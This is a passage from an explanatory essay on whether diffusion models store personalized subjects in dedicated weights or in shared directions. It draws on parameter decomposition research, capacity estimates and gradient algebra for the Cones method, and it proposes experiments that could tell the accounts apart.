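| Subtract the cat's part | (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Switch off the first weight | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Switch off the second weight | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither weight is used only for the cat, so switching off either one disturbs the teapot. But subtracting the cat's part from the weights removes the cat and leaves the teapot unchanged. The cat's part is a direction in weight space, which specifies an amount for every weight, rather than a list of weights.

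Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights behind this fact may lie in several layers, yet a single vector in weight space can represent all of it. Removing that vector should change the output when the network needs the fact, and make no difference otherwise. If $\theta$ is the list of all the network's weights, the general claim is that

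$$\theta=\sum_c P_c$$

where each mechanism $P_c$ is a list as long as $\theta$. Dedicated weights are then a special case, in which no weight has a nonzero entry in more than one mechanism.

### Splitting real weights into parts

Methods that look for these parts are called parameter decomposition. Braun and colleagues search for parts that add up to the original weights, are individually simple, and are needed only a few at a time. In a small network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, their method found a part for each function, and the parts used many of the same neurons. Switching off half the parts raised the error only slightly when the parts needed for the current input stayed on, but much more when that half included the needed parts. Some parts also contributed slightly to computing a second function.

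This is good evidence that mechanisms can overlap in the same neurons and still be largely separable. Braun and colleagues call it "compressed computation" because they couldn't establish whether it depends on inputs being rare, as superposition does.

Their method took a lot of computation, since every part is as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced this by splitting each matrix into parts of the form $uv^{\top}$, where $v$ is the direction a part reads from its input and $u$ is the direction it writes to its output. A matrix can have more of these parts than it has rows or columns. During training, small helper networks predict which parts are needed for each input, and the method shrinks the others by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. On a toy network with 40 concepts in 10 dimensions, it recovered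 the direction of every concept almost perfectly.

The first method had split the output matrix of the 100-function network into roughly one part per function. The new method found a single large part that all the functions use, and the researchers attribute the earlier split to a badly chosen setting. So a plausible split can be wrong, and a function with its own part in one matrix may share one with other functions in the next.

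Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then split a language model with 67 million parameters into parts. They found about 10,000 parts in use in total and about 205 for any one token. When they varied the number of parts the method could use from half to four times the original number, the number it did use hardly changed, which suggests that the parts reflect the model and not just the method. Most parts in the attention layers they examined were spread over several heads.

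One part was active mainly at the start of emoticons. The researchers made the model complete emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face, by changing only the direction this part writes to. A conventional add-on trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose a favourable case. The example still shows what a fairly dedicated part looks like. This part is a direction across a whole matrix rather than a set of weights with no other use.

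The separation is far from complete. With only the parts judged necessary for each token, the model did about as well as the original had after 12 percent of its training. Removing "unnecessary" parts could also wreck the output when a search deliberately looked for the worst combination.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, raise the more basic problem that many different sets of parts can add up to the same matrix. They narrow the choice by tying each part to a feature of the model's activations. This connects the two versions of superposition, because each part of the weights reads or writes a direction in the activations. On one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, an automated judge picked the odd one out of five examples 62 percent of the time for their parts and 20 percent of the time, which is chance, for parts found by the method of Bushnaq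 and colleagues. That method's parts had seemed quite interpretable in the smaller model, so it may not carry over easily to larger ones.

All these experiments used toy networks or language models, and Bushnaq and colleagues list vision models as future work. The experiments show that weights can store overlapping mechanisms, but they don't show whether Stable Diffusion stores a subject such as a cat this way.

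### What each account predicts

If each subject has dedicated neurons, its weights matter for that subject and little else. Under superposition, subjects share weights, so changing them for one subject should usually affect others. The table compares five predictions with the evidence so far.

| Point | Dedicated weights | Shared weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the set unique? | Yes, other sets fail | No, many sets work | Never measured for one subject; two searches for a cat and a pot agreed on 53% |
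| Overlap between subjects | Below chance | At or above chance, higher for similar subjects | 2.42% for one pair in one matrix; similar subjects never measured |
| Side effects on other prompts | None | Small for most, larger for related words | A few pictures of ordinary teddy bears, still varied; unrelated prompts never measured |
| More subjects, or similar ones | No loss beyond the original model's trouble with crowded prompts | Growing loss, worst for similar subjects | About 1.15 subjects recognized per picture for two, three or four; two dogs blended; plain joining never scored |
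| Clean removal | Subject gone for good, nothing else harmed | Traces remain or other content suffers | Never measured for a personalized subject; most memorized photographs recoverable |

The overlap figure is probably above chance, so it supports the dedicated-neuron account less than it seems to. Liao and colleagues also warn that there is "no guarantee" that different concepts get distinct neurons.

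The decline with more subjects is the best-measured result and favours shared neurons, but the inference is weaker because the original model also struggles with crowded prompts. The blending of the two dogs points more clearly to sharing, but the only evidence for it is a few sample pictures.

The closest evidence on side effects is Shi and colleagues' work on erasing nudity, but they studied features in the text encoder rather than weights in the noise predictor.

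### How many subjects could have their own weights?

Not every possible subject can have its own weights. If each set takes up 1.32 percent of the weights, then

$$\frac{1}{0.0132}\approx 75.8$$

so at most 75 sets can avoid overlapping. With 1,000 subjects, the sets would contain 13.2 times as many weights as the model has available, and each weight would belong to about 13 sets on average. This holds however the sets are arranged.

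How much of the model a joined set switches off does depend on the arrangement. For $k$ random sets, the expected share is

$$1-(1-0.0132)^k$$

Joining random sets would switch off 5.2 percent of the cross-attention weights for four subjects, 12.4 percent for ten and 48.5 percent for fifty. With 1,000 sets, only about 30 of the 19.2 million weights would stay on. For comparison, Kowalczuk and colleagues found that switching off 10 percent of the weights in certain feed-forward layers badly damaged image quality. If real sets overlap more than random ones, joining them switches off fewer weights, but only because the subjects share more of them.

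A stricter threshold would give smaller sets and leave room for more subjects, but not for all of them. Even with one weight per subject, 19.2 million weights couldn't cover every person in the world, let alone every animal and object. The method is also supposed to work for any subject a user brings, including ones that didn't exist when the model was trained.

The argument doesn't rule out distinctive sets, since two sets can share some weights and still differ in most of them. It is also weak for a handful of subjects. With four random sets of average size, the other three would together contain about 3.9 percent of any one subject's weights. A user with a cat, a pot, a chair and a pair of sunglasses could therefore have four nearly separate sets, regardless of how much the sets would overlap with a thousand subjects.

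### The best case for dedicated weights

A defender of dedicated weights should therefore make only the weaker, more plausible claim that the network has a limited group of weights with a special role for each subject, even if some of them also do other work. A set covering about 1 percent of the weights makes the subject appear in new scenes, whether those weights are set to zero or given carefully trained values. Two different searches for the same pair of subjects find many of the same weights. When Liu and colleagues taught a model a dog and then a chair, the model could still generate the dog.

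Parameter decomposition lends this claim some support. If a language model uses about 2 percent of its parts for each token, and some of those parts have narrow functions, an image generator may be similarly specialized. Cones might then be roughly identifying a specialized part by selecting the weights where that part is strongest.

But a mask is a poor tool for finding such parts. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss earlier methods that learn masks over single weights, and think the masked networks are very unlikely to work the way the original does. They also describe an extreme case, where someone invents a separate part to produce the right output for each input. Such parts would reproduce the network's behaviour on those inputs but reveal nothing about how it works. They rule this out by requiring an explanation of the network's behaviour on one input to still hold after adding or removing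 parts that matter only for other inputs.

Cones also fits a separate mask to each subject and has no such requirement. A comparable test would keep the cat's set switched off, also switch off random portions of other subjects' sets, and check whether the cat still appears. Liu and colleagues show pictures only for combinations of complete sets, and only for a few groups of subjects.

### The best case for shared storage

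Shared storage explains why methods as different as Textual Inversion, SaRA and Cones can all add a subject. It also explains why results get worse as more subjects are added, and why seemingly removed content can come back.

Some sharing is unavoidable in Stable Diffusion, because its narrowest value matrices have only 320 outputs for many thousands of words. Dravid and colleagues also found a beard direction that is shared between people, so it would be odd if each cat were stored in its own separate weights.

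Little of the evidence comes from Cones itself, which weakens this case. The clearest demonstrations of shared weights come from toy networks that researchers designed to have more functions than neurons. Recovering a memorized photograph after an edit shows that the information survived, but it could equally have survived in a dedicated group of weights that the edit missed. Nobody has examined what else the weights in a Cones set do.

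### A small set can push in a shared direction

A middle position is consistent with the main findings on both sides. On this view, switching off the small set of weights produces the subject by pushing the layer's output in a direction that many other concepts also use. The algebra of the Cones score supports this view.

Consider a single word. Let $e_i$ be its $i$-th text feature and $g_j$ the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's $j$-th output. The slope for the weight that connects them is

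$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=e_i\,g_j$$

These slopes form a matrix of the same kind as the parts in parameter decomposition, with one direction to read and one to write. It usually involves nearly every weight. Cones multiplies each slope by the weight itself:

$$s_{ij}=W_{ij}\,e_i\,g_j$$

Switching off the weight changes output $j$ by $-W_{ij}e_i$. If the score is positive, as it is for every selected weight, this change has the opposite sign to $g_j$, so it lowers the subject loss, at least for a small change. Switching off these few weights together approximates a change that a retraining method could spread over the whole matrix. In practice, the gradient sums contributions from several words, many noisy pictures and the loss on other cats, so the real pattern is a mixture of such directions.

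Many different sets should be able to produce a similar push, because about half of the 768 weights behind an output should have the right sign and an average set switches off only about ten. The search will still tend to pick the same weights because it favours large ones, so high agreement between repeated searches would not prove that a set is unique. A better test would repeat the search while excluding every weight in the first set. This second search should fail if the dedicated account is right. If the middle position is right, it should find another set that works, perhaps a somewhat larger one because the best weights are no longer available.

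This position explains why the weights don't need precise values, since only their combined effect matters. It also explains why similar subjects interfere with each other most, and why Cones 2 could replace the sets of neurons with one stored direction per subject.

The recovery of memorized photographs also fits. After NeMo had switched off its units, Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered 73 percent of the images with only one step of optimizing the text embedding. They suggest that the input doesn't have to be exact as long as it steers the model towards the memorized image. If so, NeMo's units affect only the steering.

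Some existing findings fit less well. A push in one direction should have a gradual effect, but Nguyen and colleagues found that multiplying certain weights by 1.5 didn't change recognition, while doubling them almost eliminated it. Later layers, or the classifier that labelled the pictures, could turn a gradual change into a sudden one, but the simple algebra doesn't predict a sudden change. It also doesn't explain why sets for four subjects are larger than four average sets combined.

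It is also unclear which layers Cones searches. If it searched self-attention, $e_i$ is a feature of the developing picture rather than of a word. A push learned for one teddy bear should then spread more easily to other teddy bears, which would make it harder to explain why a prompt without the identifier still produces varied teddy bears.

Any of three results would count strongly against the middle position. The first is that a second search fails when it can't use the weights in the first set. The second is that the sets for two similar dogs, found separately, can be combined without any blending of the dogs. The third is that removing a small group of weights erases one personalized dog without harming others, and optimized embeddings fail to recover it.

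Parameter decomposition could also test the accounts more directly. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying their method to the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes *Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* as a concurrent alternative. That method decomposes gradients instead of weights, so it could start from the gradients that Cones computes. Researchers could fine-tune Stable Diffusion on each of twenty cats separately, then decompose all twenty changes together. If each cat needed a few components that the others didn't use, a weaker version of the dedicated account would still hold, with each cat having its own directions in weight space rather than its own individual weights. If the cats used the same components in different proportions, the model would be storing them as combinations of shared features.
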